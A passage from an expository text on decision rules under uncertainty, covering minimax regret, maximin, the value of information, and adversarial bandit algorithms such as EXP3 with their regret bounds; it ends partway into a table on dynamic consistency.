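That calculation assumes the agent knows that the unknown arm is either much better or much worse than the safe one. If the gap Δ between the two averages could be any size, the agent needs roughly 1/Δ² trials to detect it. Each trial may add Δ to the regret, so learning adds about 1/Δ, while failing to learn adds at most ΔT. Regret is largest when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, where it is on the order of √T. For a million rounds, a good policy's regret is therefore in the thousands at most, still a small fraction of what an agent could lose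 by never exploring. (The next section describes an algorithm that does nearly as well even if an adversary sets the payoffs.) All of this assumes that a bad trial does no harm beyond the round it takes up.

### Shortfalls the agent never discovers

The agent explores because Savage's definition counts the 30 units it would miss in the good state by staying on the safe arm, even though it would never find out about them. Bonanno's version of minimax regret counts only the shortfalls the agent learns about, which reverses the result. After a hundred rounds on the safe arm, the agent has seen only payoffs of 0.5. Both states are still possible, and in one of them it made no mistake, so its known regret is zero, the lowest any policy can achieve.

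Such an agent has a reason to avoid evidence, since trying the unknown arm could only show it that it had lost something. Bonanno's version may fairly describe a person who would rather not know, but it is a poor criterion for a learner. It makes the safe arm unbeatable because that arm teaches the agent nothing.

### Evidence that a minimax regret agent won't buy

Even with Savage's definition, minimax regret does not value every piece of relevant evidence. In *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani (1992) argues against Savage's claim that the ladder objection applies only to payoffs. He gives an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic and maximin is not. He then proves that in sequential problems with two final acts and a finite number of states, for every table of payoffs or regrets with at least three states, there is an experiment that makes the minimax rule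 ultrapessimistic.

A third state can have this effect in the ladder example. Suppose a defect may be a visible crack or a hidden one. The agent can order an inspection, which always finds a visible crack but never a hidden one. Using a ladder with either kind of crack has a regret of 9, and replacing a sound ladder still has a regret of 2.

Before the inspection, the agent minimizes its largest regret by using the ladder with probability 2/11, which gives a largest regret of 18/11. After a clean inspection, the agent can't tell whether the ladder is sound or has a hidden crack, so it must use the ladder with the same probability in both states, and it cannot get the larger of their regrets below 18/11. The inspection therefore doesn't reduce the largest regret, and the agent would pay nothing for it. The agent would act on the result of a free inspection, but only because of the admissibility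 rule for breaking ties. Replacing a visibly cracked ladder is better in that state and makes no difference in the others.

Side payments can make a maximin agent want the same inspection. Suppose the shop refunds 2 if the ladder has a visible crack, and the manufacturer pays 20 if it has a hidden one. Neither payment depends on what the owner does with the ladder, so the regrets stay the same. But the hidden crack is now a good state for the owner, so a maximin agent need only worry about the other two states, which the inspection can tell apart. The inspection raises its guarantee from about −0.64 to 1, so it would pay up to about 1.64 for evidence that is worth nothing to the minimax regret agent.

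Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, accepts that such experiments exist but thinks they do limited damage. In some problems, no experiment has any value to a maximin agent, but one can always devise an experiment that a minimax regret agent would pay for. An experiment that reveals the state lets the agent choose the best act every time, so its regret falls to zero. If its largest regret was positive before, it gains by paying any fee smaller than that regret. With the original ladder payoffs, a maximin agent would not pay for even a perfect test, because its guaranteed payoff stays at −1.

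Sadler also points out that a Bayesian would never pay for some relevant experiments. A Bayesian who thinks the ladder is defective with probability 1 percent gains nothing from the 90 percent test, because a failed test would raise that probability to only about 8 percent, and using the ladder remains the better choice until it exceeds 18 percent. This makes Parmigiani's result less damaging as a comparison between rules, but the two agents refuse for different reasons. The Bayesian thinks the test is unlikely to matter, while the minimax regret agent refuses the inspection even if hidden cracks are almost unheard of.

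How an agent gathers evidence can matter as much as what the evidence costs. In Savage's three-coin puzzle, an agent that looks at a randomly chosen coin reduces its largest regret from 4 to about 3.67, including the fee. If it always looks at the first coin, its largest regret rises to 5, because a penny there might be the odd coin or one of a pair, and the agent still has to guess after paying the fee. Choosing at random helps because the agent then has some chance of looking at the right coin in every state.

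An agent can run only the experiments its environment offers. In an ordinary bandit, these are enough to distinguish any two states with different best arms, because at least one arm must have a different average payoff in the two states, and repeated trials of that arm will eventually reveal the difference. This guarantee can fail when the agent observes something other than the payoff that counts.

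### Data from somewhere else

Montiel Olea and colleagues study a planner with this difficulty, who has estimates of a program's effect only from other countries. This is a case of *partial identification*, in which even unlimited data may not reveal the better choice. Unlike a maximin planner, a minimax regret planner responds to the estimates, but in a peculiar way.

Let k be the most by which the program's effect at home can differ from its effect in the most similar country, and let σ be the standard error of the estimate from that country. If k is less than about 1.25σ, the only minimax regret rule is to adopt the program if a weighted average of the estimates is positive. If k is larger, there are infinitely many minimax regret rules, and none of them simply adopts the program once an average of the estimates passes some cutoff. The planner uses only the estimate Y from the most similar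 country, and for some values of Y it assigns the program to part of the population.

One of these rules gives the program to nobody if Y is below −ρ, to everybody if Y is above ρ, and to a fraction (Y + ρ) / 2ρ of the population if Y is in between. Here ρ solves ρ = k[2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1], where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another rule gives the program to a fraction Φ(Y/s) of the population, with s = √(2k²/π − σ²). In an illustration that Montiel Olea and colleagues base on an earlier empirical study, k is 18.75 and σ is 3.9. With an estimated effect of 20, the first rule gives the program to everybody and the second gives it to about 92 percent. Any mixture of the two rules is also optimal.

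All these rules have the same largest regret, k/2, or about 9.4 here. It occurs when the true effect in the similar country is zero. The effect at home could then be anything from −k to k, and the program reaches half the population on average. This regret does not depend on the standard error σ, so once σ is below about 0.8k, a more precise estimate has no value to the planner. This is Parmigiani's problem in a realistic setting, since more data from abroad cannot distinguish the two states that produce the largest regret.

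The planner can use another criterion to choose among the tied rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues favor the first rule because it splits the population over the narrowest range of estimates, and they argue that officials may be reluctant to give a program to only some people. In certain special cases, as σ shrinks, this rule also approaches the split Manski derived for a planner who knows the exact bounds on each treatment's effect. On the older dispute, they think that results for realistic sets of states make ultrapessimism a greater concern for maximin than for minimax regret. Their own theorems support this, since the minimax regret planner adopts the program if the estimates are good enough.

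### When the agent cares about a percentile

So far the agent has judged a policy in each state by its average payoff. A cautious designer might prefer a low percentile, such as the payoff that only one case in ten falls below. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, show that this choice can remove any incentive to use data.

In one model, a decision maker sees a finite sample of outcomes between 0 and 1 for two treatments, then chooses one of them, aiming for a high α-quantile of the resulting outcome. The α-quantile is roughly the value that a fraction α of outcomes do not exceed. A decision rule's regret is the better treatment's α-quantile minus the α-quantile the rule achieves. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, the worst possible. Minimax regret therefore ranks a rule that uses the sample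 no higher than one that ignores it, whatever the sample size.

A case without data shows why. With α = 0.99, the decision maker flips a coin to choose between two treatments. One always has an outcome of 0. The other has an outcome of 0 with probability 0.985 and otherwise 1, so its 0.99 quantile is 1. Under the coin flip, the probability of a 0 is 0.9925, just high enough to lower the quantile to 0. The regret is therefore 1, although the expected outcome is only 0.0075 lower than under the better treatment. A sample doesn't remove the problem, because for any given rule there are distributions under which it chooses the inferior treatment just often enough to lower the quantile.

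The results for a new treatment tested against a familiar one are closer to those for the bandit. Suppose the decision maker knows that the familiar treatment's quantile is q and has a sample of outcomes for the new one. Never using the new treatment has a maximum regret of 1 − q, because the new one's quantile might be as high as 1. Any rule that sometimes uses the new treatment can have a regret of q. If q is above one half, the only minimax regret rule is therefore to stay with the familiar treatment, whatever the data show. If q is below one half, always switching is optimal, also regardless of the data. With q = 0.6, for example, staying limits the regret to 0.4, while any rule that sometimes switches can have a regret of 0.6.

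Stoye showed in 2009 that minimax regret does use the sample when the agent cares about average outcomes. With binary outcomes and a sample of matched pairs, the agent must choose the treatment with more successes. The failure for quantiles comes from their sudden jumps. It does not require exotic distributions, since Guggenberger and colleagues find that the result for samples of both treatments holds even if every outcome is either 0 or 1. It does depend on their applying the quantile to the luck of the sample and the luck of the outcome together. They discuss alternatives that treat the two separately, such as averaging the quantile over samples, but those versions generally have no known solution.

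### Evidence of unknown quality

The agent may also not know how reliable its evidence is. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study an agent that sees n independent signals about which of two equally likely states is true. Each signal points to the true state with the same unknown probability π, which can be anything from 1/2 (pure noise) to 1. The agent reports a probability for one of the states, and its regret is the expected squared difference between its report and that of a Bayesian who knew π. The agent therefore incurs regret for misreading useful signals but not for failing to learn from worthless ones.

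Che and colleagues reject maximin because it makes the problem trivial. An agent that maximizes its lowest payoff plans for the worst case, π = 1/2, where signals are pure noise, so it ignores the data. Earlier maximin models avoided this by assuming that signals are at least somewhat informative. Under minimax regret, ignoring the data produces large regret if the signals turn out to be good. With a single signal, the agent moves its report from 1/2 to 3/4 in the direction of the signal. This is halfway between the correct responses to noise and to a conclusive signal, and its regret is 1/16 in either case.

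With more signals, the worst case becomes subtler. An adversary choosing π would mix pure noise with a weak signal of precision

π = 1/2 + c/√n, where c is about 0.8,

choosing the weak signal slightly less than half the time. The rate 1/√n is the only one that preserves the agent's difficulty as n grows. If the signals were stronger than that, a large sample would reveal both their quality and the true state. If they were weaker, even the informed Bayesian would learn almost nothing, and the agent could safely ignore them. The reasoning is the same as for the gap of 1/√T in the bandit. Che and colleagues prove that the rate also holds for other finite sets of signals and for other standard ways of scoring a belief.

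The agent's largest regret therefore never reaches zero. It falls from 1/16 with one signal to about 1/30 as the number of signals goes to infinity, and it falls this much only if the agent chooses its rule before seeing the data. If the agent instead guarded against the worst precision separately for each sample it might see, its largest regret would not fall as the number of signals grew.

These results concern an adversary that can weaken the signals as the sample grows. If π is fixed at any value above 1/2, the minimax regret agent learns the truth. Its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to e^(−C√n), with C = 4c(2π − 1), so it learns faster from better signals. The error of a Bayesian who knows π shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dn) for some positive D. To double the exponent, the minimax regret agent needs four times as many signals, while the Bayesian needs at most about twice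 as many.

In small samples the agent can overreact. If π is 0.6, the correct report after one signal is 0.6, but the agent reports 0.75. In large samples it almost always underreacts, because it keeps allowing that the pattern may be noise. If 60 of 100 signals point to one state, a Bayesian who knows π is 0.6 is more than 99.9 percent sure of that state. The minimax regret agent is about 88 percent sure, according to the large-sample formula of Che and colleagues.

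## The EXP3 algorithm and regret against an adversary

In the two-arm bandit, the unknown arm had a fixed average payoff, so early trials were evidence about later rounds. An agent may have no reason to assume that payoffs have a fixed average. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of repeatedly choosing a route to send data through a network. How well each route performs can change over time, and it may be impossible to know which statistical assumptions fit.

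The *adversarial bandit* therefore makes no such assumptions. Before play begins, an opponent writes down a payoff between 0 and 1 for every arm in every round. The agent knows the number of arms, K, but in each round it sees only the payoff of the arm it picks. Each possible table of payoffs is a state in Savage's sense. The problem first appeared in *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995). There need not be a real opponent, because a guarantee that holds for every table also holds for the actual one.

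### Maximin against an unrestricted opponent

One of the possible tables contains only zeros. Every policy earns 0 on it, and no policy can earn less than 0 on any table, so every policy guarantees exactly 0, which is the maximin value. Wald's rule therefore ranks all policies equally, including one that learns quickly and one that plays arm 1 forever. Discarding inadmissible policies doesn't remove the policy that always plays arm 1, because any policy that sometimes leaves arm 1 does worse on some table where only arm 1 gives a reward.

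If the agent knows that one arm gives a reward of 0.5 in every round, any chance of trying another arm lowers its guaranteed reward, as in the two-arm bandit. Playing the known arm forever is therefore the only maximin policy. Without a known arm, the agent has no preference among policies, so it has no reason to learn in either case.

The table of zeros is harmless under a regret criterion because every policy earns the same reward on it and so has a regret of 0.

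### What to measure regret against

For any given table, the best sequence of choices picks the highest-paying arm in every round. If the agent measures its regret against that sequence, learning is again pointless. Suppose the opponent gives a payoff of 1 to one randomly chosen arm in each round and 0 to the rest. The best sequence earns T, while every policy earns T/K on average, so every policy has a largest regret of at least T(1 − 1/K). An agent that ignores its observations and picks an arm at random in every round never exceeds this regret. A no-data rule is therefore optimal under minimax regret too when regret is measured against the best sequence.

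The policy against which regret is measured is the *comparator*. Research on adversarial bandits mostly uses the best single arm in hindsight, which gives the *external regret*:

external regret = max over arms i of [ x_i(1) + … + x_i(T) ] − the policy's expected total payoff,

where x_i(t) is the payoff of arm i in round t. Auer and colleagues call it "weak regret". With two arms and 100 rounds of the random payoffs just described, the best sequence earns 100 but the better of the two fixed arms earns only about 54 on average. An agent that earns 50 has an external regret of about 4 instead of a regret of 50.

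External regret can be negative, since a policy that switches arms at the right time can beat every fixed arm. Regret can also be measured against comparators between the two extremes. Auer and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against any sequence of at most S stretches, each on a single arm, is on the order of √(SKT ln(KT)). This bound is useful if the best arm changes rarely, but it becomes trivial as S approaches T.

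Even the best fixed choice is too strict a comparator in some problems. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, describes a guessing game in which the agent never learns whether it guessed right, so its regret grows in proportion to the horizon whatever it does. Aldo Rustichini's less strict comparator is the best result the agent could guarantee given what it can observe. It is related to the maximin comparator discussed in a later section.

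### How EXP3 works

No deterministic policy can keep its external regret small. An opponent who knows the policy can predict which arm it will pick in each round and give that arm a payoff of 0 and all the others a payoff of 1. The agent then earns nothing over T rounds. It picks at least one of the K arms at most T/K times, so always playing that arm would have earned at least T(1 − 1/K). With two arms and 100 rounds, the regret is at least 50. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, choosing at random keeps the opponent from anticipating the agent's choice and lets the agent estimate the payoffs of all the arms without bias.

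EXP3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It keeps a weight for each arm, starting at 1, and has one parameter γ between 0 and 1. In every round it takes these steps:

1. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get a probability. Multiply this by 1 − γ and add γ/K, so that every arm keeps at least a small chance.
2. Draw an arm at random with these probabilities and observe its payoff.
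3. Divide the payoff by the probability that the arm had of being drawn. This is the arm's estimated payoff for the round. The estimate for every other arm is 0.
4. Multiply each arm's weight by e raised to the power of η times its estimated payoff, where the *learning rate* η is γ/K.

In an example with two equally weighted arms, a learning rate of 0.1 and no mixing with γ, each arm has a probability of 0.50. The agent draws arm 1 and receives a payoff of 1, so the estimated payoff is 1/0.50 = 2. The weight of arm 1 becomes e^0.2, or about 1.22, while that of arm 2 stays at 1. The new probability of arm 1 is 1.22/2.22, or about 0.55. Mixing with γ = 0.2 changes this probability to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.54.

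The division in step 3 corrects for how rarely the agent sees some arms. If an arm has probability p and would pay x, its estimate is x/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. As lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) show, the average is

p × (x/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = x,

whatever the opponent has written in the table. For example, an arm that pays 0.6 and has a probability of 0.2 gets an estimate of 3 in one round out of five and 0 in the other four, for an average of 0.6. The agent thus has a fair estimate for arms it did not play, but a very noisy one if p is small.

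### Why a neglected arm needs another chance

Auer and colleagues add the mixing because an arm that starts badly may improve after the agent has stopped playing it. Suppose there are two arms and 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 for the first 2,500 rounds and 0.5 after that, while arm 2 gives 0 at first and then 1. Without the mixing, and with a learning rate of about 0.008, the probability of playing arm 2 falls to roughly one in a billion by round 2,500, so the agent will almost certainly never play it again. The agent's total reward is then about 1,300 less than the 7,500 it would have received by always playing arm 2, even though its estimates are unbiased throughout.

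The mixing prevents this by keeping every arm's probability at or above γ/K. If the agent draws an arm at that minimum probability and receives a payoff of 1, the algorithm multiplies the arm's weight by e, or about 2.7. A few dozen such draws are enough for the agent to start drawing a neglected arm often again.

Neu's *Easiness in Bandits* uses another remedy in a shorter version of the algorithm. The agent lowers an arm's weight when the arm incurs a loss, defined as 1 minus the payoff. In the example, arm 1 loses 0.5 in every round after the change, so its weight keeps falling until the agent tries arm 2 again. This version needs no mixing. In the worked round, a payoff of 1 on arm 1 is a loss of 0 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a payoff of 0 would lower the probability of arm 1 from 0.50 to about 0.45.

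### The upper bound

The version with losses also has the shorter proof. Here ℓ_i is the loss of arm i in a round, ℓ̂_i is the estimate of that loss, and L̂_i is the sum of arm i's estimates over all rounds. The proof tracks the total weight of the arms in two ways.

The total weight at the end is at least the weight of any single arm i, which is e^(−ηL̂_i), so it stays high if even one arm has a small estimated loss.

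The total weight also depends on how the agent has done. It starts at K, and each round multiplies it by the sum of p_i e^(−ηℓ̂_i) over the arms. Because e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 for z ≥ 0, this factor is at most

1 − η × (the agent's loss) + (η²/2) × Σ p_i ℓ̂_i².

So if the agent loses a lot, the total weight falls. Taking logarithms and combining the two bounds gives, for every arm i,

the agent's total loss − L̂_i ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) × (the sum of p_i ℓ̂_i² over all arms and rounds).

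It remains to average over the agent's random draws. L̂_i averages to the arm's true total loss. Each term p_i ℓ̂_i² averages to ℓ_i², because the squared estimate is ℓ_i²/p_i² and occurs with probability p_i. That is at most 1, so the sum over K arms and T rounds is at most KT, and

external regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

A low learning rate makes the first term large because the agent is slow to leave bad arms, while a high one makes the second term large because the agent overreacts to noisy estimates. The bound is smallest at η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), where it equals √(2KT ln K). Auer and colleagues proved the same rate for their version with mixing, with a constant of about 2.63 in place of √2.

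For two arms and 100 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.083 and the bound is 16.7. (At the rate of 0.1 in the worked example, it is 16.9.) For a million rounds the bound is about 1,665, or less than 0.002 per round. This holds against every payoff table, so it also limits what the agent can lose relative to a safe arm. If one arm always pays 0.5, the best fixed arm earns at least 500,000 over a million rounds, and EXP3 earns at least 498,335 on average. Over 100 rounds, however, the same argument guarantees only 33.3 out of 50. (Algorithms that protect the safe arm's payoff more closely come later.)

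These guarantees hold on average over the algorithm's own random draws. Auer and colleagues warn that because rarely drawn arms produce such large estimates, a single run can have much higher regret, on the order of T^(3/4), which could mean tens of thousands over a million rounds. They therefore give a modified algorithm, Exp3.P, that adds a bonus to the estimates of uncertain arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is on the order of √(KT ln(KT/δ)). A designer who worries about unlucky draws as well as unfavorable states would prefer this kind of bound.

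### The lower bound

No algorithm can do much better. Auer and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any horizon, some way of assigning payoffs makes its expected external regret at least

(1/20) × min( √(KT), T ).

Their proof uses a non-hostile opponent that picks one arm at random to be the good one before play begins. In every round, the good arm yields 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and 0 otherwise, while each of the other arms yields 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Each time the agent plays one of the other arms, it receives ε less on average than if it had played the good arm.

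The agent needs roughly 1/ε² observations of an arm to tell whether it is the good one, as with the gap Δ in the previous section. With T rounds and K arms, it gets about T/K observations per arm. The opponent therefore sets ε to about √(K/T), which makes 1/ε² about T/K, so the agent has just too little data to find the good arm reliably. It then plays ordinary arms in a sizeable share of the T rounds, and each such round adds ε to its regret, for a total on the order of εT, or √(KT). The full proof makes this precise by measuring how much the good arm changes the probability of each sequence of observations.

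The difficulty thus comes from a shortage of information, which an agent also faces when the arms are ordinary random ones. This result is compatible with Lai and Robbins's theorem that regret need only grow in proportion to ln T in bandits with random payoffs. Their theorem holds the arms fixed while the horizon grows, so the agent eventually has enough data. In the lower bound, the opponent chooses the arms based on the horizon, making the gap smaller when the agent has longer to play.

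The two bounds have very different constants. For two arms and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 71 and the upper bound is about 1,665. But both bounds grow at the same rate with the horizon, and apart from constants they differ only by a factor of √(ln K).

### Removing the logarithm

Neu reports that this factor is a real defect of EXP3, since Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi showed that no better analysis can remove it. It is small for a few arms but grows without limit. A change in how the agent turns estimates into probabilities gets rid of it. In EXP3 the probability of an arm shrinks exponentially as its estimated total loss grows. An algorithm called PolyINF, which Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2009, makes it shrink more slowly. In one version the probability is

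p_i = 4 / [ η² (L̂_i − z)² ],

where z is the number below all the estimated losses that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Arms that look bad therefore keep more probability than under EXP3, and their estimates are less noisy.

PolyINF's regret is at most 2√(KT). This bound is lower than EXP3's if there are at least eight arms. For a thousand arms and a million rounds, it is about 63,000, compared with about 118,000 for EXP3.

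Algorithms built for hostile opponents usually learn more slowly than necessary when each arm has a fixed average payoff. To address this, Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use the same formula with a learning rate that declines over time. Earlier researchers had tried starting with a method for fixed averages and switching permanently to a cautious one if the payoffs looked adversarial. Tsallis-INF needs no such test, and neither the horizon nor the type of opponent has to be known in advance. Its regret is on the order of √(KT) against any payoff table and on the order of ln T if the arms have fixed averages. Zimmert and Seldin also bring the constant in the √(KT) bound to within a factor of 15 of the best known lower bound. The constants depend on the version of the algorithm and the proof, and the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves a looser bound of 32√((K − 1)T) for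 payoffs between 0 and 1.

Zimmert and Seldin also tested *Thompson sampling*, a Bayesian method that plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data. It did slightly better than Tsallis-INF when the arms had fixed averages near 0.5. They then let the arms' averages move up and down together, keeping the difference between them constant. Thompson sampling's regret grew almost linearly with the horizon, while Tsallis-INF's grew only logarithmically. An agent that relies on a wrong model of its environment can explore badly even if one arm is always the best.

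### How EXP3 relates to Savage's rule

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, define the minimax regret of such a problem as the lowest worst-case external regret of any policy, where the worst case is taken over all payoff tables. This is Savage's rule with a smaller comparison class. Savage compared each act with the best available act, which here could be any sequence of choices. External regret compares the agent, which may use any policy, only with the K policies that never change arms. Without this restriction, as shown above, picking arms at random forever would be optimal.

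EXP3's regret grows at close to the minimax rate, but EXP3 isn't the exact minimax regret policy. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that some policy has an external regret of at most √(2KT) on every table. Because the logarithmic factor in EXP3's regret can't be removed, its worst-case regret exceeds this bound when there are enough arms. With few arms, the proof for EXP3 gives only an upper bound on its regret, which doesn't rule out a better policy.

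Their proof shows that the minimax regret equals the regret of the best Bayesian policy under the least favorable prior, and then bounds the Bayesian regret for all priors at once, without identifying the better policy. The ladder problem had the same structure, but there the least favorable prior and the best policy were easy to find. They are harder to find in an adversarial bandit, where a prior covers whole tables of payoffs. An algorithm like EXP3 is attractive because it needs only K weights and a few lines of arithmetic per round.

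EXP3 also does not use what the agent knows. In the two-arm example with 100 rounds, a policy designed for the two possible states kept its largest regret to about 1.2, while EXP3 guarantees only that regret stays below 16.7. EXP3's bound is larger because it must hold for every possible table.

### Opponents that react

So far the opponent has been *oblivious*, meaning that it fixes the payoffs in advance. An *adaptive* opponent can let each payoff depend on the agent's earlier actions, as a competitor, a customer or a physical system might. EXP3's bound on external regret still holds against an adaptive opponent, but *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that the bound no longer means much.

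External regret compares the agent's payoff with what a single arm would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. But an adaptive opponent might have moved differently if the agent had played that arm from the beginning. The comparison is therefore with someone who secretly plays the arm while the opponent keeps reacting to the agent's actual choices, which nobody could do. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for external regret against adaptive opponents.

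The measure can even reward bad behavior. Suppose that whenever the agent plays a certain arm, the opponent makes every arm pay nothing in the next round. An agent that always plays this arm earns almost nothing, but its external regret hardly grows, because in each round the other arms would have paid nothing either. Arora and colleagues remark that such an algorithm learns only to make its competitors look bad.

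They propose *policy regret* instead:

policy regret = max over arms i of [ the total payoff from playing i in every round, with the opponent reacting to that ] − the policy's expected total payoff.

This is closer to Savage's definition. If a state describes how the opponent would react to every history, a comparator's payoff in that state must include the reactions it would cause. The two kinds of regret are equal for oblivious opponents.

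No algorithm can keep its policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. Consider an opponent who looks only at the agent's first choice. If the agent chooses arm 1, all later payoffs are 0, and otherwise they are all 1. An agent that starts with arm 1 has no external regret from the later rounds, because both arms then give 0. But always playing arm 2 would have earned 1 in each of those rounds. With two arms, the agent must have at least a one-half probability of starting with one of them, and the opponent can choose that arm as the one that leads to zero payoffs. The expected policy regret is then at least (T − 1)/2, or 49.5 over 100 rounds.

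EXP3 is also vulnerable to a subtler opponent, who runs a copy of the algorithm and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that copy assigns to it. Arora and colleagues show that the probabilities then approach equality and that the agent's total loss grows in proportion to the horizon. If the agent stuck to one arm instead, the opponent's copy would shift probability away from that arm, and its losses would shrink.

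Stronger guarantees are possible when the opponent has limited memory, so that each payoff depends only on the agent's current choice and its previous m choices. A penalty for switching arms is an example with m = 1. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into batches, play one arm throughout each batch, and give the algorithm only the average payoff. The first m rounds of a batch still reflect choices from earlier batches, but after that the payoffs are the same as if the agent had always played that arm. Longer batches reduce the share of rounds affected by earlier choices, but they also give the algorithm fewer averages to learn from.

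With the best batch length, EXP3's policy regret is at most about

(m + 1) (7K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For two arms, m = 1 and a million rounds, the batches are about 47 rounds long and the policy regret is at most about 43,000. The average shortfall per round still goes to zero as the horizon grows, but much more slowly than against an oblivious opponent. The agent doesn't need to know m, but the opponent's memory must be limited.

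### How learning can favor a predictable arm

An agent can come to prefer a safe arm without being told to be cautious. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies *ε-Greedy*, a common algorithm that picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average payoff so far. In the paper, ε shrinks slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring entirely. The algorithm then has no regret in the long run, in the sense that the probability of playing an arm with a lower average payoff goes to zero.

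Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, so neither is better for a learner that maximizes average reward. Haupt and Narayanan prove that ε-Greedy nevertheless plays the predictable arm with probability approaching 1.

The cause is uneven sampling. If the variable arm has a lucky run, its average rises above 0 and the agent plays it often, so new results soon correct the estimate. After an unlucky run, the average is below 0 and the agent plays the arm only during its rare random picks, so the low estimate can last for a very long time.

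Regret does not measure this preference when the averages are equal, because neither choice adds regret. In simulations, however, Haupt and Narayanan find that the bias also lasts a long time when the variable arm is slightly better. They worry about uses such as lending, where an algorithm might turn down applicants from groups with more variable credit histories even if they are just as likely to repay.

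They test two corrections. One adds a bonus to the estimate of any arm the agent has seldom played, which removes the bias for any number of equally good arms. The other gives more weight to results from arms that the agent was unlikely to choose. Dividing each payoff by the square root of the arm's probability makes ε-Greedy neutral between two arms if it explores enough. Dividing by the probability itself, as EXP3 does, overcorrects in their simulations and makes ε-Greedy favor the variable arm. These results do not establish how EXP3 behaves, since it also chooses arms differently from ε-Greedy.

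## How each criterion handles added options and plans over time

In the adversarial bandit, the choice of comparator determined whether learning was worthwhile. This choice also matters in small problems, because adding an option can raise the standard by which a minimax regret agent judges the existing ones, even if the agent never takes the new one.

Suppose a safe act yields 4 in both states, while an exploratory act yields 1 in state 1 and 8 in state 2. A third act, which may or may not be available, yields 9 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The agent cannot randomize.

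| Act | Payoffs in states 1 and 2 | Regrets without the third act | Regrets with the third act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4, 4 | 0, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Exploratory | 1, 8 | 3, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Third | 9, 0 | – | 0, 8 |

With only the first two acts, the minimax regret agent explores, because the largest regret from exploring is 3, compared with 4 for the safe act. Adding the third act raises the best attainable payoff in state 1 from 4 to 9. Exploring now falls 8 short of the best payoff in that state, while the safe act falls 5 short, so the agent switches to the safe act. A maximin agent picks the safe act in both cases.

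Randomizing reduces the change but doesn't prevent it. With only the first two acts available, the agent explores with probability 4/7. Adding an act that pays 6 and 0 lowers that probability to 2/7, even though the agent never takes the added act.

### Chernoff's objection and Milnor's axioms

Savage credited this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and compared the agent to a shopper who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will take a duck instead of a chicken. Savage agreed that a rule with this property cannot be selecting the best act, but nobody he knew claimed that it did. He defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb for cases where "best" has no practical meaning. He found the behavior less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available.

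Maximin avoids Chernoff's objection but violates a principle that Savage valued more, that a comparison of two acts should not depend on states in which they yield the same result. If we add a state in which the safe and exploratory acts both yield 0, a maximin agent becomes indifferent between them.

The mathematician John Milnor compared decision rules axiom by axiom in 1954. One of his axioms requires that adding an option leave the ranking of the old ones unchanged. Minimax regret violates this axiom, but maximin satisfies it. Another axiom requires that the ranking stay the same when every option's payoff in one state rises by the same amount. Minimax regret satisfies this one. Maximin violates it, which is why the tax and the bonus in Savage's three-coin puzzle could change a maximin agent's choice.

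Milnor showed that, given a few basic requirements, the only rule satisfying both axioms is to treat all states as equally likely. The weakness of that rule is that it depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If the agent splits state 1 into two states with identical payoffs, the exploratory act's average falls from 4.5 to about 3.3, below the safe act's 4. An agent without probabilities therefore has to let something arbitrary influence its choices.

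Later work extended the axiomatic approach to credal sets. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) characterizes a form of minimax regret that combines Savage's rule with judgments of likelihood.

### Whether the menu should matter

Chernoff objected partly because the final choice can depend on the order in which an agent eliminates alternatives, as Hayashi (2008) recounts in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*. An agent that first sets aside the third act and then compares the other two will explore, while one that compares all three together will play safe. Anyone who controls the list of options can also influence the agent's choice by adding an option it won't take.

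Under minimax regret, an unchosen option matters because it affects how large a mistake the agent can make. Hayashi imagines a range of acts between doing nothing, which pays 0, and a full investment, which pays a in state 1 and −b in state 2. A maximin agent does nothing even if a is very large and b very small. With a = 10 and b = 1, a minimax regret agent invests 10/11 of the maximum, for a regret of about 0.9 in either state. If the maximum investment doubles, the agent doubles its own. If it kept its original investment instead, its regret in state 1 would be about 10.9.

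This reply works if the added option is real, because an agent that could have earned 9 and received 1 did miss 8. It doesn't justify responding to options the agent could never carry out. A designer who uses minimax regret therefore has to defend the list of options as well as the list of states.

### Abandoning a plan

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if a policy it judges best at the start is still best, by its own criterion, at every later point it reaches. Bayesian agents are dynamically consistent if they update by Bayes's rule, but agents that use maximin or minimax regret may not be.

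In an example from Hayashi, an investor can sell a stock now, after one period or after two. In the first period, the price rises by 5 or falls by 7. In the second, it rises by 14 or falls by 4 if it rose in the first, and rises by 11 or falls by 9 if it fell. The table gives the investor's total gain on each path.

| Plan | Up, up | Up, down | Down, up | Down, down | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
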